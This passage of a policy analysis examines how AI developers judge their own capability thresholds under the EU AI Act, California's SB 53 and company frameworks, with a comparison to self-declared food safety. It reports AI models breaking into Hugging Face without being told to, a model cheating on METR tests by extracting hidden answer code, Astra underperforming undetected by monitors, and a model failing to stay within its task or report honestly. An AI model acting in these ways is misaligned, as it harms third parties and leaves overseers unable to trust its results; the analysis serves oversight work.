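With its notice, the company may argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might show, for instance, that the model performs far worse than others of its size. The Commission must reject the arguments if it finds them insufficiently substantiated, and the model then counts as one with systemic risk.

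If a company fails to report a model that it should have reported, the Commission can designate the model itself once it learns of it. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A company whose model the Commission has designated in this way may ask it to reconsider, but only after six months and only for new reasons.

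Article 52 thus reverses the position under a safety framework, because the duties apply unless the developer persuades someone else that they should not. The Commission can also check the trigger fairly easily by comparing a company's figure for computing power with the number of chips it used and how long it ran them, without having to agree on what a "hardened" target is.

This test is simple, but computing power is only a crude measure of danger. Article 52 can establish that a model is among the most powerful, but not whether it can help someone build a weapon. Every leading developer's main model was trained with far more than 10^25 operations, so for these companies the article settles only that the extra duties apply. They must still assess their models' dangerous capabilities and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

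The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives AI developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Each signatory writes a framework with its own risk tiers, defined by what a model can do, and decides before release whether the risk is acceptable. It gives the framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. It must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early enough for qualified evaluators and found none.

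Under the code, too, the developer first determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, using its own definitions, but the Commission does not have to accept that determination. It can demand documents, ask for access to the source code, and evaluate the model directly or through independent experts. If an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request further safeguards. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses such a request risks the same fines that apply to other breaches. With worldwide turnover of €20 billion, it could owe up to €600 million. It could challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

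### Reviewers who can comment but not decide

The voluntary checks give outsiders more access than American law does, but less authority than European law gives the Commission. Anthropic's policy is the most detailed. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, which describes its models' dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Section 3.6 of the policy commits Anthropic to external review of a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the company has removed so much from the public version that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions.

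Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. A model is highly capable "if we conclude" that it crosses the very demanding threshold for automated research. The redactions are extensive enough if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that they are, which offers some protection against executives who would rather avoid a review. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. These powers are probably the policy's most useful safeguard, because the Trust has no financial stake in the company.

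In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will for now be "grading its own homework". They accept that few organisations can carry out external reviews, but think a promise from Anthropic to work with new ones would encourage people to set them up. Anthropic describes external review as an experiment and says it aims for regular public reviews.

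Reviewers would see nearly all of a report, except what is withheld to comply with the law or protect legal rights. They may publish their disagreements, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they reveal no confidential information. But they receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "make the ultimate determination" and send it to the board and the Trust. Anthropic gives it to the reviewers within a week of that and asks them to comment within 30 days. It says it will try to move their review ahead of the board's. If the reviewers conclude that a model is too dangerous to use, Anthropic has to let them say so but does not have to stop using it.

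The policy also provides for an outside check of Anthropic's procedures about once a year, but this check does not cover "substantive outcomes". Anthropic also shares each unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected breaches anonymously. These employees may be better placed than any reviewer to notice a missing test result, though they depend on Anthropic for their jobs.

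In his September essay on pacing, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators within the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This goes further than reviewing a finished report, because an embedded evaluator can watch a team make a decision and ask why it repeated one test and not another. Neither man offered the evaluators a veto, and the agreements OpenAI signed in November also leave decisions about training and release to the company.

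The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has even less force. AP reported that President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies had signed an agreement to "self-police". It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI took part. Trump described it as "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. It does bring in companies that had promised less than Anthropic and OpenAI, and officials could now cite those companies' signatures when criticising them.

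Anthropic's policy suggests that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough. Anthropic does not claim that its own arrangement is ideal.

### Rewriting the rules alone

A state that regrets a treaty clause has to persuade the other parties to amend it, or leave the treaty. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

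Version 3.0, of 24 February, dropped the implied promise to pause if Anthropic could not keep the risk from its models acceptably low. One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was the fear of falling behind careless rivals. Another was that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies ended. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, but thought its uncertainty gave it a poor case for asking other companies and governments to act.

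Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its higher standards alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which says security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and developers will probably need help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund report a further justification for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a higher threshold. Such a finding would have led to very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. This incentive is the main weakness of letting a developer judge whether its own threshold has been crossed. Anthropic could have reduced it by having someone else make the finding, but mostly did so by making the consequences lighter.

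The blogger thezvi had already complained that the change broke promises people had relied on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he assessed the new text on its own terms and found little in it that would bind the company. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but it judges the strength of its own argument. The policy also contains no check that a model must pass before release. He concedes that a government with a veto over releases might abuse it, and says he knows of no process that everyone could trust to judge such arguments.

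Williams and Freund were also negative at first, but came to think that an honest account of what the company would do was better than a promise it would not keep. They say version 3.0 is less troubling because the old pledge to pause had always had an escape clause. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if any rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This history also supports the critics, since Anthropic had already broadened the exception once before abandoning the pledge.

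The same rewrite also removed a threshold. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of two thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk that its models pursue goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 kept only one threshold, based on the higher of the two. Anthropic still addresses the subject, because it had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and the new Risk Reports cover it too.

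Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3, dated 26 May. Version 3.0, as thezvi quotes it, covered help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with weapons whose damage could go "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. He called this "a super high threshold". The revised text covers weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19, so a less destructive weapon now qualifies.

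To cross the revised threshold, a model must also replace the scarce expertise that is now the main obstacle, so that a well-funded team could design, test, produce and spread the weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that helped greatly with design but not with production might not reach that level, so it is hard to say whether the revision made the threshold easier or harder to cross overall. Anthropic explained publicly that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". A partner government asked to accept a change of this size in an arms control treaty would have wanted to know which weapons and which helpers the new text did not cover.

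The remaining threshold for automated research changed twice more. Part of it depends on AI progress doubling in speed, and in April Anthropic explained that it meant progress itself, not researchers' productivity. The difference is large. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective computing power, doubling the speed of progress fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase. In July the company said that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools speed research up dramatically but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace of progress steady. Anthropic argued that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. It may be right, but it settled a disputed question about its own obligation by choosing the less demanding reading.

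Frequent revision has some merit. Nobody in 2023 could have written good definitions for the models of 2026, and a company stuck with bad ones would spend its effort on the wrong dangers. Anthropic also publishes every version with a list of changes, so critics can compare them. SB 53 similarly requires a developer that makes a material change to a covered framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the justification to be good, and it does not stop a company from raising a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it.

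### Where the conditions for review now hold

International judges could review states' exceptions because the judges had jurisdiction, the opponent was entitled to sue, the state relying on the exception could not change the text on its own, and that state had given reasons that the judges could compare with its conduct. California now meets the first condition, jurisdiction, for developers. Its courts do not need a company's consent to hear a case, whereas the International Court of Justice needed France's.

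The right to sue is narrower. In California it belongs to the Attorney General, so people endangered by a mistaken finding depend on him to sue, much as beIN depended on Qatar. He has a larger staff than any of them and can sue without having suffered a loss. But he has many other laws to enforce, and he may not know there is anything to investigate, because a company that wrongly clears an internal model sends the state only a summary in its own words. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may be his best source of information.

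A developer's reasons are now easier to obtain. The developer must summarise its assessments when it releases a model, describe and justify its redactions, and keep the unredacted documents for five years. An investigator could compare what the developer published with what its staff wrote at the time, which is how the WTO panel found that Saudi Arabia had contradicted its own policy. But the developer can still rewrite its framework, so the Attorney General can hold it only to the version in force when the developer acted.

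The European Union comes closer to meeting all four. The Commission can act without waiting for a victim, companies cannot amend the AI Act, and signatories of the code have to explain each release decision in a report. Developers can still revise their own frameworks, but doing so does not change their legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. A company might fairly object that the Commission both investigates and decides, but it can challenge the decision in court.

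Regulators had made little visible use of these powers by December 2026. New York's law was not yet in effect, and Illinois's audits were more than a year away. In California, a watchdog group had complained that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Commission had been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August. It usually starts with a request for information under Article 91, which must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The request obliges the developer to explain itself to a regulator that can act on the answer, though it decides nothing about the model.

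The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, may provide another outside check. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken promises in privacy policies as deception. It could try the same argument against a developer that advertised a safety framework and did not follow it. On 30 September 2026 Reuters reported that an agency official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into developers including Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported that it had been under way for weeks. The inquiry may end without a lawsuit or a settlement.

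## How developers decided on their own thresholds in 2025 and 2026

Regulators had barely used their powers by December 2026, so most of what outsiders know about how developers apply capability thresholds comes from the developers' own announcements. In several cases, developers applied stronger safeguards to a model without having proved that it needed them. Two of OpenAI's decisions drew public objections, one in which it read a duty narrowly and another in which it did not say whether a model had reached the Critical threshold.

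### Safeguards applied in doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, safeguards that combined tighter security against theft of the model with filters against dangerous requests. Its policy at the time required these safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not found that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but said it could not clearly rule the ability out, as it had done for every earlier model, because its models' knowledge of the subject had improved so much.

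OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI later said it had already outlined stronger safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the threshold.

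In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from rating a model below its High threshold to treating a later one as High as a precaution. It described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, as "very capable" in the field but below High, and expected later models to cross the threshold "in the near future". When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI wrote in the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High but could not rule it out. It therefore applied its High safeguards for cybersecurity for the first time. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). The safeguards are the same under both descriptions, but only Altman's is a finding about what the model can do.

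Self-judging clauses have no close equivalent of these precautionary designations. A government that is unsure whether it faces an emergency can keep trading, so its treaty duty stays in place. OpenAI's framework has no general rule about doubt, so an uncertain developer takes on extra obligations only if it chooses to. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter, since it required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show otherwise.

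This caution was also manageable for both companies because a model at ASL-3 or High can still be sold once its safeguards are ready. Adding those safeguards may take less time than proving that the model lacks a dangerous ability. By February 2026 OpenAI was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology. These designations are good evidence that a developer will accept extra work and some annoyed customers, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if the cautious answer meant stopping development.

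### A dispute over what the framework means

When a model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework also calls for misalignment safeguards before the company uses the model internally on a large scale. These are meant to stop the model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Within days of the GPT-5.3-Codex release, the watchdog group the Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. It argued that the company had broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

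OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had set out this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said that the model had not shown such autonomy in "proxy evaluations", tests that stand in for a direct measurement, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

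Critics disputed both OpenAI's reading of its criteria and its finding about the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI seemed unwilling to admit it had not followed its plan or updated it before the release. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

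OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense. A model that hacks well but loses track of its work after an hour is unlikely to do much damage on its own initiative, so a rule against rogue behaviour could reasonably apply only to models that can both hack well and stay on task for longer. But SB 53 would have allowed the company to write that condition into its framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

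OpenAI's treatment of doubt is harder to defend, because it was cautious about one ability and lenient about another in the same release, and being lenient saved it work. It could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, so it applied safeguards. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but it took the lack of a demonstration of that ability as sufficient grounds for leaving out the other safeguards.

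No authority has publicly settled the matter. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53, and the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### A dispute over whether models had reached Critical

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, OpenAI placed its new family of models below Critical in cybersecurity. It explained that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra could find vulnerabilities and "pieces of exploits" but had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing. Between 11 and 13 July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability.

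Several specialists thought OpenAI had reached the level at which its framework required it to halt development. Calvin said it "looks awfully like" the unreleased model had met the Critical criteria and asked whether OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). Johnston thought the models were over the threshold on "a plain reading". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

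The break-in fit parts of the definition well, since OpenAI had confirmed that the models found and used previously unknown flaws, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Whether it fit the rest was debatable. The first of the two Critical conditions covers zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", and Johnston conceded that this might require more serious exploits than the models had used, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. The same condition refers to "many" hardened systems, and a break-in at one company may not satisfy that.

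The second condition avoids both difficulties, because a model meets it by planning and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish. A sceptic could still deny that Hugging Face was a hardened target. The definition also leaves unclear whether a model's abilities include what many copies of it can do together. Axios reports that most of the framework dates from 2023, when such questions were hypothetical.

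OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) updated its public disclosure to say that the stronger model was an internal research prototype, which it had never meant to release and had since deactivated. It also said it would take its completed review to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee "under our Preparedness Framework".

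The lack of any plan to release the prototype did not put it outside the framework. Once a model under development reaches Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". Yet the company seems never to have published a rating for it:

| Date in 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Unreleased prototype | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Treated as High, below Critical | Not yet public | Not yet public |
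| 21–29 July | No new rating | No rating, but OpenAI promises a review under the framework | No rating |
| 7 August | Assessed at High | No rating | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical |
| 18 August | No new rating | No rating | May meet Critical |
| 26 August | No new rating | No rating in OpenAI's account of the incident | May be Critical |
| 1 September | No new rating | No rating | Meets Critical |

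OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the prototype as "highly capable" and attributes most of the break-in to it, but does not assign it a level. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra the first model it was "designating at this level", which implies that it had not designated the prototype Critical. That statement does not show whether the advisory group had examined the prototype and found it below the threshold or had made no finding. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the company's first model "to reach" Critical. Taken literally, this means that the prototype had fallen short, but OpenAI offered no evidence for this.

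OpenAI did much of what a Critical rating would have required. It shut the prototype down, encrypted it, restricted researchers' access to it, and suspended many experiments with other models. A public rating would still have been useful because it would have shown how OpenAI interprets "hardened" and "many" when the evidence is a real attack. If the company had judged the prototype Critical in late July, outsiders could also have asked whether any other model in development was equally capable, about two weeks before OpenAI raised that possibility about Astra.

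The break-in also reopened the February dispute. OpenAI had argued that misalignment safeguards were required only when High cyber capability came with long-range autonomy. The models that attacked Hugging Face had worked independently for days, so Johnston asked Nolan where the safeguards were. OpenAI had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. It could answer that the duty concerns large-scale internal deployment and that these models were being tested. That answer would show a gap in the rule, since a developer is most likely to switch safeguards off when it tests for dangerous capabilities.

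California's law, SB 53, did not require an answer either. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily.

### How Astra went from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI was much more open about Astra, which it says had no part in the break-in. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. By 18 August it was describing "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold, and on 1 September it said that Astra met it.

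During this period, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. It also suspended a "significant number" of Astra experiments until they could move to more secure systems, and gave safety research priority in the move. OpenAI began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools, and estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

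OpenAI supported the final rating with automated tests and attacks that its experts supervised. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. On this version, Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and produced much less text. It also found and used two unreported flaws.

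The expert-led tests came closer to the threshold's wording. Astra built a chain of exploits against a hardened browser, so that opening a single web file let the attacker run commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

This evidence is impressive, but it does not match the definition word for word. A browser and an operating system are important targets, though perhaps not "many" critical systems. OpenAI also did not say which of the two Critical conditions Astra had met. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, told reporters that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". That paraphrase resembles the first condition but omits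 the requirement that the exploits be "of all severity levels", and it sounds less demanding than "without human intervention". OpenAI appears to have read its definition broadly in finding the threshold crossed, and few people would object if it erred on the side of caution.

During the 25 days of doubt, OpenAI had made no finding that would trigger its duty to halt development at Critical. It voluntarily paused a good deal of work but continued smaller experiments under stricter controls. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, after setting new security requirements, and announced four days later that Astra was Critical. By then it also considered its safeguards good enough for release, so the duty to halt never visibly took effect.

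OpenAI can fairly say in its defence that it had to run Astra to find out whether the model was Critical, and that it acted while still in doubt, though the text did not require it to. But a developer that wanted to avoid the duty could follow the same sequence, by not deciding whether its model was Critical until it had met the conditions for continuing.

The judgment about safeguards was also more convenient for OpenAI than the rating. The company found that Astra's protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase with no number attached. OpenAI reported that, in tests with prompts designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent would have to get past further filters and monitoring. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is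 safe enough for a model at the highest level of danger, and OpenAI made the judgment alone when it was about to launch the product. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first raising the possibility of Critical capability, and initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

Later that month OpenAI withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a reason unrelated to capability thresholds. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and reporting honestly on its work. The decision shows that a developer can give up a planned launch on its own judgment. But Jain's statement did not specify the bar, so if OpenAI had then released a slightly better model, outsiders could not have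 told whether the model had met the bar or OpenAI had lowered it.

### Anthropic's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's 2026 policy has one threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. The company continued to apply safeguards designed for the lower threshold. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but wrote that without its safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

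These two statements are compatible under the threshold's revised wording, which Anthropic dated 26 May, two weeks before the finding. A model could speed up a well-funded team considerably without replacing the leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit.

The revision made the threshold harder to cross in one respect and easier in another, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5 would have crossed it under the old wording. The timing does not prove that Anthropic changed the text to suit the model. A company has an innocent reason to clarify its terms before a difficult assessment, and Anthropic published the change before the finding, as critics said OpenAI should have done in February. But when a company drafts the text, tests the model and announces the result within two weeks, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it changed the wording for clarity or to suit the model.

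### An outsider judges the same question

In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave its own opinion that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI gave METR access to the model, including a version with its restrictions removed and the model's unedited reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored such attempts:

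| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them robust. It based its opinion mainly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI went further and placed GPT-5.6 Sol below even the High threshold for self-improvement. METR's opinion supports OpenAI's finding on the higher threshold but leaves open whether the model reached High.

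METR acknowledged that its independence was limited. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR said that it changed no conclusions because of their review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on secret information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

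The episode also shows that an assessor can inherit gaps in a developer's information. METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had caught several incidents of misbehaviour, because this suggested that the monitoring would also catch worse ones. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all of its work with models that use tools. METR itself had said that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot fully check such matters, because doing so takes deep access to a company's systems.

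### What good-faith review would catch

A court or regulator could adapt the three steps the WTO panel used in the Russian transit case to a developer's decision. It would first decide for itself what the framework requires and whether the relevant facts exist. It would then ask whether the developer gave an honest and specific reason for its decision, and finally whether the decision plausibly followed from that reason.

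The first step would probably decide the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The panel rejected Russia's reading of Article XXI without calling Russia dishonest. A reviewer who agreed with Calvin that the framework was clear could likewise rule against OpenAI, even if the company sincerely believed its own reading.

If the reviewer found the text ambiguous, OpenAI would probably win. It had published a specific reason with the model, before anyone complained. Its proxy tests and expert opinions would meet a minimum standard of plausibility, even if better tests might have produced a different answer. OpenAI would fail a good-faith review only if its records contradicted the published reason, for instance by showing that staff had believed the safeguards were required and had devised the autonomy condition to save time.

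Judge Keith's stricter approach to the Djibouti case would let a reviewer examine more of OpenAI's decision. He asked whether the official had considered the right matters. A reviewer following him could ask how the Safety Advisory Group interpreted the earlier model's benchmark results, and why uncertainty counted in favour of safeguards for hacking but against them for autonomy. OpenAI would have to answer, and might be able to do so well.

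The July rating of GPT-5.6 Sol would most likely pass a good-faith review. OpenAI's reason was that the model had failed to complete certain attacks in tests, and a later break-in cannot prove that the company disbelieved this on 9 July. The rating is harder to defend from 7 August, when OpenAI repeated that the model was at High without explaining how the break-in was consistent with that reason. A reviewer could demand an explanation, and OpenAI could plausibly reply that the unreleased prototype had done most of the damage.

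A reviewer could not apply the second and third steps to the prototype, because OpenAI has published neither a finding on it nor a reason for one. A state that relies on a security exception must at least invoke it, and a court can then test the claim. A reviewer could still apply the first step and decide whether the prototype met the Critical definition, but would need access to the deactivated model or to records of what it did. Djibouti won its one point against France because their convention required reasons for a refusal. A similar duty to explain every threshold determination would have made OpenAI's silence a breach, whatever the right rating was.

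OpenAI rated Astra Critical after it broke through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in tests. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the prototype's real attack on Hugging Face met the same standard or, if it didn't, why not. The targets may have been less well defended, or the attack may have depended too much on many copies working together. The panel in the piracy case ruled against Saudi Arabia by asking whether its conduct fitted its own stated policy. A reviewer could similarly check whether OpenAI's two ratings are consistent, without deciding how dangerous either model was.

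### Why the published cases are a poor sample

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often developers judge their thresholds correctly. Developers have good reason to publicise a precautionary designation, because it makes them look responsible and explains to customers why a model refuses some requests. They also publish negative findings on models they sell, as with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Mythos 5. But they may never publish a finding that an internal model has not crossed a threshold. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's prototype only because it broke into someone else's systems.

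Suppose a developer makes 40 threshold determinations in a year. It publishes the five that lead to stronger safeguards and the ten negative findings on models it releases, but not the 25 negative findings on internal models. If every published decision is right and five of the unpublished ones are wrong, the developer has a perfect public record even though it misjudged one case in eight. The real numbers could be much better or worse.

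The cases are also a poor basis for comparing companies. Both public disputes concern OpenAI, but OpenAI had published definitions specific enough for critics to check its conduct against them. The Midas Project would have had fewer grounds to criticize a developer with a vaguer framework or none. Neither dispute would have arisen if OpenAI had not disclosed the safety report in one case and the break-in in the other.

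Findings that a model has not crossed a threshold may also become harder to trust as models improve. OpenAI reported that when it instructed Astra to underperform in tests, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it. This evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. Still, such findings rest mainly on low scores, so a developer that cannot detect deliberate failure could honestly report a wrong result.

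## What happened in other industries where companies judged their own thresholds

AI developers have judged capability thresholds for about three years, mostly out of public view. American food companies, aircraft makers and nuclear plant operators have judged comparable questions about their own products for decades, and government investigators have examined some of their decisions in detail. These companies also resemble AI developers more than states do, because they sell products for profit and a legislature can bind them without their consent.

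How much the regulator sees depends on the industry. A food company can decide that an ingredient is safe and tell nobody. An aircraft maker's own employees make the decision on the regulator's behalf. A nuclear operator must record its decision and keep the record for inspectors.

### Food ingredients that companies declare safe

In 1958 Congress required companies to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before adding new substances to food, but exempted any substance that is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). According to Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026), people originally took this to mean common ingredients such as vinegar and flour, but companies later used the exemption for new substances too. A company can conclude that its new sweetener is GRAS and start selling it. That conclusion works like an AI developer's finding that its model has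 not crossed a capability threshold.

The law sets a strict test, but the company decides whether it has the evidence to meet it. Qualified experts must generally agree that science has shown the substance to be safe for its intended use. Mondaq's *US Food And Drug Administration Publishes Proposed Rule* (2026) notes that a substance not widely used before 1958 needs evidence of the same quantity and quality as the FDA would require to approve an additive.

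In 1997 the FDA invited companies to voluntarily notify it of their conclusions, and by March 2025 it had filed more than 1,200 such notices. Holland & Knight also report that at least 1,000 substances had reached the market without a notice by 2011. A company can withdraw its notice if the FDA's scientists raise doubts, and companies had withdrawn about 15 per cent of notices by 2013. The FDA now complains that some products stay on sale after companies withdraw their notices and it stops evaluating them.

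Neltner, Alger and Maffini (2013), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, studied who made 451 food additive safety decisions that companies reported to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. A manufacturer's own employee made 22 per cent of them (The Pew Charitable Trusts, *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews*, 2013). Employees and company-selected consultants together made more than 35 per cent (Food Safety Magazine, *Study Finds Widespread Conflicts of Interest in Food-Safety Decisions*, 2013).

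Expert panels made the remaining 290 or so decisions, but the manufacturer or its consultant chose each panel. One person sat on 128 of the panels (44 per cent), and 78 per cent of them included at least one of the ten experts who served most often.

NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* quotes a critic who replied that the researchers should be pleased to find such a distinguished toxicologist on so many panels. He had a point, since few people are qualified for this work and a company has good reason to want the best of them. But an expert whom companies hire 128 times also has a reason to avoid a reputation for saying no.

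The study counted only conflicts of interest, so it does not show that any of the 451 ingredients was unsafe. It also covers only decisions that companies chose to report. Companies may have been less careful with the decisions they did not report, or they may have left them unreported just to avoid paperwork and publicity.

In 2022 the meal company Daily Harvest recalled a lentil and leek product after nearly 400 people reported falling ill, more than 130 of whom went to hospital. The company identified tara flour, a protein-rich ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree, as the likely cause. The ingredient was unreported, and the FDA had never reviewed it. In 2024 the agency concluded that tara flour did not meet the GRAS standard.

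In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. directed the FDA to explore ending unreported GRAS decisions. On 10 August 2026 the agency proposed to make notices mandatory, except for uses it has already reviewed, and it is accepting comments until 9 December. According to The National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026), the FDA had long maintained that mandatory notices would take too many resources.

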